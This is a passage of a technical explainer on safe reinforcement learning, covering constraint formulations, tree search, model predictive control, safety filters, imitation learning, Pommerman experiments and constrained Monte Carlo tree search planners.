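# Using Search and Planning to Make Learned Policies Safe

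## Safe reinforcement learning, planning, and what it means to transfer safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning for board games, robots, data-centre cooling and fine-tuning language models. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action from an observation in one pass and is usually a neural network.

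Reinforcement learning involves trial and error, and some errors cause damage. A planner can help because it simulates the consequences of several possible actions before choosing one, and a simulated crash does no damage. But planning takes time at every decision and needs a model of the environment, and a robot at work may lack the time or the model. Researchers have therefore tried using the planner to train the policy. Transfer, in this sense, means changing the policy so that it acts on what the planner found even when the planner is no longer used.

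Much of the mathematics rests on the value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state onward if it keeps to a given policy:

V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

Here r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Safety research adds a cost c(sₜ, aₜ), which is high when something undesirable happens and has its own value function, defined in the same way. Most of the field keeps reward and cost separate and puts a limit on the cost. A designer who instead subtracted cost from reward would have to decide in advance how much reward offsets a collision.

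### Three meanings of "safe"

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count seven common forms of the limit in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Three matter most here, and a claim that a policy is "safe" can rest on any one of them.

The most popular is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an environment, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep expected cost within a budget d:

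maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

According to Wachi and colleagues, it is popular because the cost has the same form as the reward, so existing algorithms work with little change.

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode (one complete run of the task) contains any failure at all. If U is the set of unsafe states, the policy must satisfy

P( sₜ ∈ U for at least one t ) ≤ δ

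Strictest is the every-step constraint, which demands with certainty that the cost never exceeds a threshold ξ:

P( c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ) = 1 for every t

If the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, setting ξ to 0 means no violation, ever.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A warehouse robot must not enter a marked strip of floor, and each step inside it incurs an undiscounted cost of 1. The designer sets a cost budget of 0.4 per episode and, separately, a 5% limit on the probability of entering the strip.

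| Policy | In 100 episodes, on average | Expected cost (budget 0.4) | Probability of failure (limit 0.05) | No violation at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the corner | 30 episodes with one step in the strip | 0.30, met | 0.30, broken | broken |
| Gets stuck | 1 episode with 50 steps in the strip | 0.50, broken | 0.01, met | broken |
| Stays parked | no steps in the strip | 0, met | 0, met | met |

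Which policy is worse depends on the harm. If the strip is hot and the robot's motor wears with every second spent there, the budget is the right measure because total exposure matters. If people walk there, a single entry is already an accident. Averages can mislead even when harm accumulates. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. A car that meets this limit on average can still strand its driver on some trips, so another variant limits the probability that the total exceeds the threshold.

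Meeting a budget can guarantee a chance constraint, but the reverse does not hold. The probability of at least one failure is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, because the probability of a union of events is at most the sum of their probabilities. A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of failure can therefore guarantee it with a budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode. Wachi and colleagues describe this as a conservative approximation, and researchers often use it because chance constraints are hard to optimise directly. In the table, the robot that gets stuck fails in only 1% of episodes, but a budget of 0.05 would still reject it. The guarantee also requires an undiscounted count, because discounting gives late failures less weight. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also notes, for robots, that a suitable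 cost can imply the chance constraint but the two problems are not equivalent.

Stricter safety limits usually reduce reward. For example, a delivery robot that stays parked passes every safety test but makes no deliveries. In a random environment, every policy may sometimes fail.

### Tree search, model predictive control and safety filters

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of simulated futures starting from the present state. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) divides each iteration into four phases. Selection moves down the part of the tree already in memory, at each node taking the action with the highest score Q(s,a) + C·√( ln N(s) / N(s,a) ). Q(s,a) is the average result of action a, N(s) counts visits to the state and N(s,a) counts trials of the action. The first term is larger for actions that have done well and the second for those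 with few trials, and the constant C sets the balance between them. Expansion adds a new node at the bottom. Simulation then plays random actions to the end of the task, and backpropagation passes the result back up the path, updating the average at each step. After thousands of iterations (typically 5,000 per move in Go, according to *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026)), the program plays the action with the most visits or the best average. The tree grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere, which saves time, but sampling can overlook a narrow danger. Świechowski and colleagues note that in chess-like games full of tactical traps, the search rates a losing move highly until it finds the opponent's refuting reply.

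Model predictive control (MPC) suits continuous quantities such as a steering angle or a dose of insulin. It chooses inputs u₀, …, uₙ₋₁ for the next n steps that minimise a total penalty, subject to a model of the system, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), and to safety limits written as constraints g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0. The controller applies only u₀, measures the new state and solves the problem again. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that the whole procedure is a fixed function from state to action, so a neural network can try to copy it. The constraints protect the system only to the extent that the model is accurate, and only over the n steps of the horizon. In *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026), the controller receives the full state and perfect weather forecasts, but the computation required still limits it to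 short horizons, such as an hour, and the solver may stop at a solution that satisfies the constraints only approximately.

A safety filter leaves the task to the policy and checks each action before the machine carries it out. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) lists its usual parts: a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy, and an intervention mechanism that determines when and how the fallback takes effect. The base filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) is very simple. It computes how much room would be left if the system began braking now, and when that falls below a threshold, it blends braking into the policy's command at a fixed ratio. Other filters use a control barrier function, a mathematical limit on how quickly the system may approach the edge of its safe region, and make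 the smallest correction that satisfies that limit. Where states and actions are discrete, a safety filter is usually called a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) distinguishes shields that remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses from shields that replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

### What a planner can teach

These methods produce several kinds of knowledge, and a learner could take in any of them.

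| Knowledge | Form | Typical origin |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action | one action for each state | the best branch in MCTS, the first input in MPC, the corrected command from a filter |
| Action distribution | a probability for each action | MCTS visit counts divided by their total |
| Values | expected reward or cost of each action | averages stored in the search tree |
| Failure probabilities | the risk of each action | exact calculation on a model of the environment |
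| Permitted actions | a set for each state | every action whose risk is below a threshold |
| Dangerous states | a label on the state | states where no action is below the threshold |

A recommended action carries the least information. It does not show whether the alternatives were fatal or merely slow, so a learner that copies it imperfectly cannot tell which errors matter. Failure probabilities distinguish fatal actions from slow ones. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state after taking it, if every later action is the safest one available. In their worked example, the shield calculates risk over the next 15 steps and permits actions with a risk of at most 5%. When no action meets that threshold, they call the state dangerous and the shield falls back on the least risky action. The risk then exceeds 5% whatever the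 shield does, which is a reason to train the policy to avoid reaching such states.

If a shield judges each action by assuming that every later action will be the safest one available, the total risk can exceed its threshold. Suppose a route has two junctions, each with a safe way round and a shortcut that carries a 4% risk of a crash. Under a 5% threshold the shield permits both shortcuts, since at each junction it assumes caution from then on. An agent that takes both shortcuts crashes with probability 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking each action separately is enough for shields that must never allow a failure. Once the specification tolerates some probability of failure, whether an action is acceptable can depend on the risks the agent has already taken, and the paper proves that no shield can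 both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy undisturbed. A network that copied a set of permitted actions perfectly could therefore still break the chance constraint the designer intended.

### Safe when, and with what switched on

Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that guarantee it only after learning has converged. Methods that use planners or filters need a further distinction, because the finished system may run with the planner or filter still active or with the policy alone. Results from one of these situations are weak evidence about the others.

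In one comparison in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained a policy for three simulated robots with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm, while a filter corrected unsafe commands. When they removed the filter, the robots all reached their goals, but 98.3% of episodes contained a collision. During training, the filter had turned many different commands into the same harmless one (action aliasing), so the policy had never experienced the consequences of its own bad commands. The policy would have looked excellent to anyone who checked only the filtered runs or only whether the robots reached their goals.

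*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent break cost limits in a simulator, where violations do no real harm, and uses the data to train a cost estimator that prunes unsafe branches from a search tree. The resulting system violated its cost limit less often than the other planners tested. But the tree search was running throughout those tests, so they show safer planning and leave open how a policy would behave without the search.

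One reason to remove the planner is to save computing time. For a team of 20 robots, the filter of Gadipudi and colleagues takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available before the next command is due, and its number of constraints grows with the square of the team's size. The policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot, regardless of team size. More generally, *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning does most of its computing in advance, whereas MPC must solve a new problem at every step.

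A lack of information can be more limiting. The same team filter needs every robot's position and proposed action, which a robot with only its own sensors and no radio link does not have. Some planners also need a simulator that can't be run during operation. Parthasarathy and colleagues assume that an accurate simulator is available beforehand but is too slow for planning during operation, when the search must use a less accurate one. In other settings, there may be no usable simulator outside the laboratory.

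Even so, the filter is worth keeping wherever it can run, as a second line of defence. But according to *Physical AI* (2026), a filter needs fresh state estimates, corrective actions that are physically possible, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. A policy that is safe without the filter is useful when one of these is missing.

### Imitation learning and its main trap

The most direct form of transfer is imitation learning, in which a learner trains on demonstrations from an expert, who can be a person or a planner. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning in which the network learns to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert encountered.

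The learner's own actions determine which situations it encounters next. A small mistake takes it slightly outside the expert's experience, where it has had no training and is more likely to make another. This difference between the situations in training and those the policy meets when acting alone is called distribution shift, and it lets errors compound over an episode. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a clear example from the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planner with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner received only features of the screen image. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations contained no examples of standing right up against one, and the cloned policy kept getting stuck there. More demonstrations did not help,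 since they showed the same well-timed jumps.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), asks the expert to label the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a first policy on them.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

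In a kart-racing game with a human expert, a cloned policy kept falling off the track no matter how much data it received, while DAgger produced a policy that never fell after 15 rounds. In Mario, the best DAgger policy travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, on stages of roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units. A planner suits the expert's role because it can label thousands of states that a person would find tedious or hard to judge. But it can also recommend actions for reasons the learner cannot observe, such as an enemy just off the screen, and those actions remain hard to imitate even after many rounds of training.

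DAgger also poses a safety problem because it lets an unfinished policy act, so the early rounds contain the failures that the designer wants to prevent. These failures are harmless in a simulator. On real hardware, designers usually let the expert make some of the decisions during data collection and reduce that share each round, which makes early accidents rarer but does not rule them out.

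## Deciding whether search has anything to teach the learner

A planner can make a learner safer only if its simulations reveal dangers that the learner would otherwise find slowly, or only by failing. Four conditions make this likely:

- There is a simulator accurate enough to trust and fast enough to run many times.
- The harm happens within the search horizon, the number of steps that the planner simulates. Five simulated seconds of driving give no warning of a battery that will run flat in an hour.
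- Safe behaviour is rare enough that trial and error seldom produces it. A learner that finds the safe actions quickly on its own gains little from a teacher.
- The program can recognise a failure when one occurs in simulation. A collision is easy to detect, whereas a customer's loss of trust is not.

Researchers have studied these conditions most closely in Pommerman, a research version of the video game Bomberman. The main study is *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019).

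### Random exploration in Pommerman

In Pommerman, players move around a grid of passages, rigid walls and wooden blocks. Only bombs can clear the wood or kill an opponent. Each bomb explodes 10 steps after a player places it, and its flames kill anyone in range. The papers call it a suicide when a player dies from their own bomb.

Kartal and colleagues calculated how often a player that moves at random dies this way. After placing its bomb, the player has five options (four directions or staying put) at each of the next nine steps, which makes 5⁹ = 1,953,125 equally likely sequences. The probability of death is the share of these sequences that end on a cell in the flames. For the four corners of a typical starting board, this probability was 0.38, 0.38, 0.39 and 0.46. With a rounded risk of 0.4 per bomb, the chance of surviving b bombs is 0.6ᵇ, or 36% for two bombs, 8% for five and 1.7%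 for eight.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) note in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that a player may need to place eight bombs just to cut a path to its opponents. They calculate that even in the most favourable case, an open board with no obstacles, a random player has a 0.16 risk of dying per bomb, so only a quarter of such players would survive eight. In the worst case, the player places a long-range bomb at one end of a narrow corridor, and only one of the 1,953,125 action sequences takes the player out of range in time.

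The reward adds to the difficulty because it arrives only at the end of the game. A player often wins because its opponent blew itself up, so the algorithm reinforces whatever the winner happened to be doing. Standard algorithms commonly learn never to place a bomb, which keeps the agent safe from its own bombs but leaves it unable to attack.

Gao and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, against opponents that never moved. After 5,000 rounds of 80 games, the success rate was still zero. They then added a lookahead module that removes any action certain to end in death. For each cell, it compares the number of steps needed to get clear of every bomb with the number left before the explosion. With this module, the same algorithm learned the task.

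### A planner among the workers

Kartal and colleagues used a more general planner, Monte Carlo tree search, and tried to train the network to choose actions as the search did. They started from A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which many copies of the agent, called workers, play separate games at the same time and update one shared network. One or more of their 24 workers chose actions by tree search, while the others played and learned in the normal way.

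In the planner's games, the program also recorded how likely the network would have been to choose the same action. The loss for those workers, the quantity that training tries to reduce, had an additional imitation term:

L = L_A3C + λ · L_PI, where L_PI = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the planner's action in state sᵢ, π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the network gives to that action, and N is the length of the game. The loss for a step is 0.69 if the network gives the planner's action a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gives it a probability of 1%. The researchers set the weight λ to 1 and did not tune it. The ordinary workers had no imitation term, but they benefited from the planner because they used the same network.

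The quality of that advice depends on the number of rollouts, the simulated continuations that the search runs before each move. Kartal and colleagues compared 75 with 150. More rollouts gave better moves, but the agent learned faster from the planner with 75, both against an opponent that stood still and against a rule-based one. They attribute this to the faster planner producing more examples in the same time, so that the other workers begin to explore safely sooner. An earlier version of the study, *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2018), found the same early advantage, but by the end of training the planner with 150 rollouts had produced a similar or slightly better policy. The main reason to use fewer rollouts is therefore faster learning.

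The number of planners also mattered. When each planner used 150 rollouts, the learner did better with three planners than with one, and about as well as with a single planner using 75 rollouts. Going from three planners to six brought almost no further improvement. Each planner takes a worker away from ordinary learning, so one planner leaves 23 ordinary workers and six leave 18. These results fit the explanation, but the experiments did not separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of how early they arrived.

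A small number of rollouts also limits what the planner can find. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a chain of states in which one of A actions leads forward and every other action forfeits the reward for good. If a search tries m random sequences of n steps, its chance of finding the way through is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

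With 10 actions and 1,000 sequences, this probability is 63% for 3 steps and about one in ten million for 10, even if the model is perfect. The Pommerman corridor has the same structure, with A = 5 and n = 9. Seventy-five random sequences would find the escape about 0.004% of the time, and a 50% chance would require about 1.35 million sequences. Tree search samples more selectively, but until one simulation survives, every branch looks equally fatal and it has no basis for preferring any. A planner with 75 rollouts is therefore more likely to teach the learner not to place that bomb than to teach it the way out. To teach safe paths, the planner must be able to find ones that the learner rarely finds. The module of Gao and colleagues can do this because it calculates escape routes directly.

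### Evidence that the policy became safer

Kartal and colleagues state that imitating the planner led to fewer training games ending in suicide, but they give no counts. They plot reward instead, averaged over three runs per curve, in a simplified game with two players on an 8 by 8 board (the full game has four players on an 11 by 11 board). The curves exclude the planner's own games, so they show how the network performs alone.

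Reward is a poor substitute for a count of suicides in this game, because a win earns +1 and either a tie or a death earns −1. The average reward is therefore 2w − 1, where w is the share of games won. A policy that wins 60% of its games scores 0.2 whether it ties the rest or dies from its own bombs in them. The rising curves show that the agents won more often. Fewer suicides probably contributed, since a dead player cannot win, but the curves don't show how much.

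*Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019) gives a direct count of self-inflicted deaths only for the planner, a tree search with 75 rollouts. In 200 games against a motionless opponent, it won 88, tied 108 and killed itself in 4. To win, it had to place at least one bomb and survive it. At the random player's 40% risk of death per bomb, a player would die about 59 times in the course of surviving 88 bombs. The learner clearly could have learned something about safety from this planner, although the many ties show that it was weak in attack. This test takes little compute, and a designer can run it before any training. If the planner fails about as often as the learner does, imitating it is unlikely to make the learner safer.

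The closest thing to a count for a trained network comes from *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues, 2019). Their network first imitated a rule-based player and then trained with PPO. In 30% of the PPO training games, a filter blocked moves that led into imminent flames. They tested the trained network in two-against-two Pommerman, including 1,000 games against opponents that never moved or placed a bomb, so every loss came from the team's own bombs.

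| Network | Filter in the test | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | off | 15.6% |
| After imitation only | on | 0.9% |
| After imitation and PPO | off | 13.8% |
| After imitation and PPO | on | 0.3% |

Checking one move ahead prevented nearly all the deaths, but the network had learned little from it. The teacher in this study was a flawed set of rules, not a search, so the result does not contradict Kartal and colleagues. But it shows that a policy can train with safety advice, improve its reward and still depend on the adviser.

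Meisheri and colleagues also found that the network often stepped back and forth between two cells, and that this inactivity had hidden some of the danger. When they added a rule to break the habit and left the filter off, wins rose from 17.9% to 61.4% and losses from 13.8% to 25.3%. A low death rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the agent was attempting.

### What planning contributes in general

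Broader studies of planning measure reward rather than safety, but they separate the ways a planner can influence a policy. The standard starting point is *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020). It examines MuZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and uses tree search to plan with that model. The researchers compared versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes in eight tasks, including Go, Atari games and simulated robots. They scored each version from 0 (an untrained policy) to 100 (the full program).

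| Search sets the training targets | Search picks actions in training | Search picks actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step only | no | no | 46.7 |
| yes | no | no | 68.5 |
| one step only | yes | no | 66.7 |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3 |
| yes | yes | yes | 100 |

The network kept most of the benefit of planning, scoring 90.3 with search switched off. The planner helped about equally by giving the network better targets and by taking it to more useful situations. Kartal and colleagues' planner-driven workers do both. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, where search during the test remained important.

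Deep search was rarely necessary. Looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Go, and too many simulations lowered the score in many tasks. Hamrick and colleagues compared agents after a fixed number of learning steps, so a shortage of examples cannot explain that decline, as it might in Pommerman. Errors in the learned model or its value estimates are a more likely cause. The finding about depth is less encouraging for safety, because two steps are enough only if the value function already accounts for what happens later. A bomb in Pommerman takes 10 steps to explode, so a two-step search that begins when the bomb is placed would not reach the explosion.

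Later work found a drawback in letting the planner choose the training actions. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied TD-MPC2, a program for simulated robots that plans a few steps ahead and uses a learned value function to estimate the reward after that. The value function is supposed to evaluate the policy network, but it is trained on data from the planner, which behaves differently. In four tasks, its estimates were 15% to 2,159% too high, with the largest error for a humanoid robot with 61 controls.

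They explain the problem with a small example. An agent starts on the left of a map, and its planner always takes it to the best end point. The agent greatly overestimates the value of a second end point, but it never goes there and so never corrects the estimate. When it later starts on the right, the error leads it to the wrong place. An agent without a planner would have visited the overrated end point early and learned its true value. A planner that always steers around a hazard could likewise leave the learner with no experience of it, much as the safety filter did for the robots of Gadipudi and colleagues.

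Lin and colleagues respond by holding the policy close to the planner. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), which builds on their method, writes the policy's objective as

maximise E[ Q(s, a) ] + α H(π) + β E[ log μ(a | s) ]

Q is the estimated value of an action, H(π) rewards variety in the policy's choices, and μ is the planner's stored distribution over actions. The last term penalises actions the planner would rarely take.

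Chang and colleagues doubt that imitation is enough. They added a planner to MR.Q, an algorithm that normally acts without one, and performance fell in 16 of 17 tasks. Yet MR.Q's model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, which usually gained from planning on one of the two benchmarks they compared. Here too, they attribute the drop to overestimated values. They also found that the planner's choices changed much more during training than the network's did, which makes the planner an unstable target to copy. They therefore train ten value functions and always use the lowest estimate. On three of four benchmarks, the resulting program beat three methods that tie the policy to the planner. The planner was running in those tests, however, so the results show how to make search work better but not which method produces the best policy without it.

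There is also evidence that training with a planner helps. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested how well TD-MPC2's value function estimated the value of a stronger policy's good actions. After training without a planner, it greatly underestimated them and gave nearly the same value to every episode, apparently because its training had not included actions that good. After training with a planner, the errors were much smaller. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a planner exposes the learner to better behaviour but removes its experience of its own mistakes, and a policy that must later act alone needs both.

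### When search teaches nothing or misleads

Search cannot detect harm beyond its horizon, and the horizon can be short. In the full game of Pommerman, four players each choose one of six actions at the same time, which makes 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations per step and about 10³¹ over the 10 steps before a bomb explodes. *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios* (Osogami and Takahashi, 2019) reports that one strong competition entry, written for speed, searched to an average depth of 2. At that depth, a newly placed bomb appears harmless, and a learner that copied the search would make the same error.

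They branched for a single step and then followed one long scenario of at least 10 steps. Opponents in that scenario may occupy several cells at once, which is impossible in the real game but covers many threats in one simulation. Agents built this way took first and third place in a 2018 competition. Designers can use the same idea when the harm is distant and its form is known, though too much pessimism would also rule out useful actions.

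A hazard missing from the simulator is harder to deal with. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal et al., 2019) describes an agent that came second among the learning entries in the same competition. The agent had trained on a version of the game in which the walls never move. In the competition version, passages at the border turn into solid wall at certain times and kill anyone standing there. A planner using the training version would have rated those cells as safe, and more rollouts would only have increased its confidence in that rating. The agent's safety filter had a smaller gap of the same kind, because it treated moving bombs as stationary.

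Finally, a correct planner can still be too slow to produce enough training examples. An earlier method for Atari games used 10,000 rollouts per move to build its training set, and Kartal and colleagues estimate that this many would take hours per move in Pommerman. Even at one hour per move, an 800-step game would take 33 days and yield 800 examples. The *Skynet* filter and network together need about 3 milliseconds per move. If designers can write a rule for the hazard, as they can with bombs, a fast check like this filter can label far more states than a general search. They can then save the search for dangers that no simple rule describes.

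## Putting a safety limit on tree search

A planner that can foresee failures still needs a rule for how many of them to accept. The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a simulation fails and then run ordinary tree search. The search maximises reward − λ × cost, where λ is the penalty per unit of cost. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs* (2022) describes the need to choose this weight as the approach's drawback. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state.)

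An invented example with a single decision shows the difficulty. Action A gives a reward of 10 and fails with probability 0.2, while action B gives a reward of 4 and never fails. The designer accepts a failure probability of at most 0.1. With a penalty of λ per failure, A scores 10 − 0.2λ and B scores 4, so the search picks A when λ is below 30 and B when λ is above 30.

| Choice | Average reward | Probability of failure | Limit of 0.1 |
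|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (λ below 30) | 10 | 0.2 | broken |
| Always B (λ above 30) | 4 | 0 | met |
| A or B on a fair coin toss | 7 | 0.1 | met exactly |

The coin toss is the best policy within the limit, but no penalty makes ordinary search choose it. At λ = 30, every mixture of A and B scores 4, so the even mixture ranks no higher than the others. This critical value also depends on the task, and would be 20 if B's reward were 6. Constrained search takes the limit itself as an input, so the user doesn't have to guess a penalty.

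### A price on cost, adjusted during the search

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, treat λ as a price that the search works out for itself. Their planner, CC-POMCP (cost-constrained partially observable Monte Carlo planning), keeps two averages for each action, Q_R for reward and Q_C for cost:

1. Simulate a path down the tree, choosing at each node the action with the highest Q_R − λQ_C plus an exploration bonus.
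2. Update both averages along the path.
3. Compare the cost of the best action at the root with the limit ĉ, and adjust the price: λ ← λ + α(Q_C − ĉ), where α is a step size.
4. Repeat until time runs out. If several actions then tie, choose among them with probabilities that bring the expected cost to ĉ.
5. Act, work out how much of the budget remains, and search again from the new situation.

In the example, A looks best while λ is below 30. Its cost of 0.2 exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Above 30, B looks best, and its cost of 0 is under the limit, so λ falls. As a result, λ settles near 30, where the two actions tie. Step 4 then solves 0.2w = 0.1, which gives A a probability w of one half.

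Lee and colleagues compared CC-POMCP with a simpler planner that forbids any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. Early simulations are so poor that nearly every action looks too costly, and the simpler planner then acts at random. They tested both on Rocksample, a task in which a rover collects valuable rocks and incurs a cost for using its sensor. With a cost limit of 1 on the smallest map, CC-POMCP incurred a cost of 0.79 and the simpler planner 12.74.

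CC-POMCP also played the video game Pong, with a cost for moving the paddle away from the centre. Under limits of 100, 50 and 30, its average costs were 99.88, 49.95 and 30.40. The tightest limit, 20, made it lose by an average score of 20.1 to 2.2, and its average cost was still 25.36, about a quarter over the limit.

### Keeping track of the remaining budget

After each move, a planner must decide how much more cost it can incur without exceeding the safety limit. In *Threshold UCT*, Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) argue that CC-POMCP does this unsoundly, so it can exceed the limit even when the explored part of the tree contains a safe policy.

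In the counterexample, the limit on average cost is 0.5. The first action leads with equal probability to a good state, where the agent can accept more cost for more reward, or to a bad state, where it incurs a cost of 1 whatever it does. CC-POMCP applies a limit of 0.5 in both states, so it incurs a cost of 0.5 in the good state and 1 in the bad one, for an average of 0.75. A sound update would set the limit in the good state to 0, because the bad state already adds 0.5 (half of 1) to the average.

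The pseudocode of Lee and colleagues confirms this, since the new budget depends on the action but not on what happened next. Their text describes a different rule, which takes the budget from the branch of the tree that matches the latest observation. That rule would avoid the error if the cost estimates were exact, so the criticism applies to the algorithm as written in pseudocode and less strongly to the idea behind it.

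Kurečka and colleagues make a similar criticism of RAMCP, an earlier planner that searches for reward alone and accounts for cost only afterwards, by solving a linear program over the finished tree. They argue that its cost budget can grow from one move to the next without justification, until the limit effectively stops constraining the planner.

Their own planner, Threshold UCT, replaces the single price with a curve at each node. The curve (a Pareto curve) holds the best reward attainable at each level of expected cost. In the example with A and B, it is the straight line from cost 0 and reward 4 to cost 0.2 and reward 10, and the points in between are mixtures. The planner works as follows:

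1. Add a new node and estimate its cost and reward by simulation. Also add a point with zero cost and zero reward, so that one bad simulation does not make the node look hopeless.
2. Pass the curves up the tree. An action's curve combines those of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and a state's curve keeps the best points from all its actions.
3. Find the corner points of the curve on either side of the budget Δ, with costs c₁ below and c₂ above. Play the costlier option with probability (Δ − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁), which in the example is 0.1/0.2, or one half.
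4. After the choice, set the budget to the cost of the chosen option (0.2 for A, 0 for B). Divide it among the possible outcomes so that the average stays within it.

If no option fits the budget, the planner takes the one with the lowest expected cost.

Kurečka and colleagues tested the three planners on grids with gold and traps, and on a simulation of a maintenance driver in Manhattan who can accept or refuse jobs. They ran each configuration 300 times. The table gives the share of configurations whose average cost exceeded the limit at the longest search time.

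| Task | CC-POMCP | RAMCP | Threshold UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grids, traps can end the run | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| Large grids, traps can end the run | 23% | 60% | 24% |
| Small grids, traps only add cost | 8% | 30% | 4% |
| Large grids, traps only add cost | 9% | 48% | 19% |
| Manhattan | 6% | 75% | 25% |

CC-POMCP stayed within the limit most often in Manhattan because it refused almost every job, and Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much there. Counting how often a planner stays within the limit also penalizes any planner that uses its full budget, since chance alone will often put its measured average slightly over. With a leeway of 0.05, Threshold UCT met the limit in every Manhattan configuration and RAMCP in 45% of them. That leeway is not trivial, as a late job there counts as 0.1 against limits that ranged from 0 to 0.6.

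### Cutting off branches with a trained critic

C-MCTS, the planner of Parthasarathy and colleagues, trains its cost estimator, or safety critic, in an accurate simulator before deployment. It runs tree search there repeatedly with different penalties on cost, which produces both reckless and cautious behaviour and therefore many cases close to the limit. The safety critic, a group of neural networks, learns from these runs. The process repeats until the planner meets the limit in the simulator.

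During operation, the planner consults the critic whenever it is about to extend the tree. For each action it adds the cost already incurred on the path to the predicted future cost, and cuts the branch if

c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁ + γᵗ Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) > ĉ

Here Q̂ is the critic's prediction. If the networks disagree by more than a set threshold, the planner ignores the prediction and leaves the branch open, so it treats an unfamiliar action as permitted. Lowering the threshold can therefore make the planner less safe. At 0.1, it ignored most predictions and exceeded the cost limit, while at 0.5 it stayed within the limit.

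C-MCTS needed far fewer simulations than CC-POMCP to earn at least as much in Rocksample:

| Map | CC-POMCP, 1,048,576 simulations | C-MCTS, 1,024 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 13.72 | 13.93 |
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 9.83 | 11.0 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 5.26 | 7.14 |

These counts leave out the work of training the critic. Parthasarathy and colleagues also gave ordinary tree search the best possible penalty in advance. The search earned more reward than CC-POMCP and kept its average cost near the limit, but many individual episodes went over the limit because even a perfectly tuned penalty controls only the average.

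In another test, wind could push the agent into unsafe squares with probability 0.3. The simulator used for planning had no wind, while the critic had trained in one where the probability was 0.25. C-MCTS avoided the windy route and had no violations in 100 episodes, while CC-POMCP took that route and had some. CC-POMCP had no information about the wind, so the result mainly shows the value of an accurate simulator. Errors in the critic's training simulator can also lead to violations, as happened when it overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor by up to 32.5%.

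This planner would cut A, because 0.2 exceeds the limit of 0.1. It would then always play B and earn 4, while a mixture of A and B earns 7.

### Limiting the worst cases

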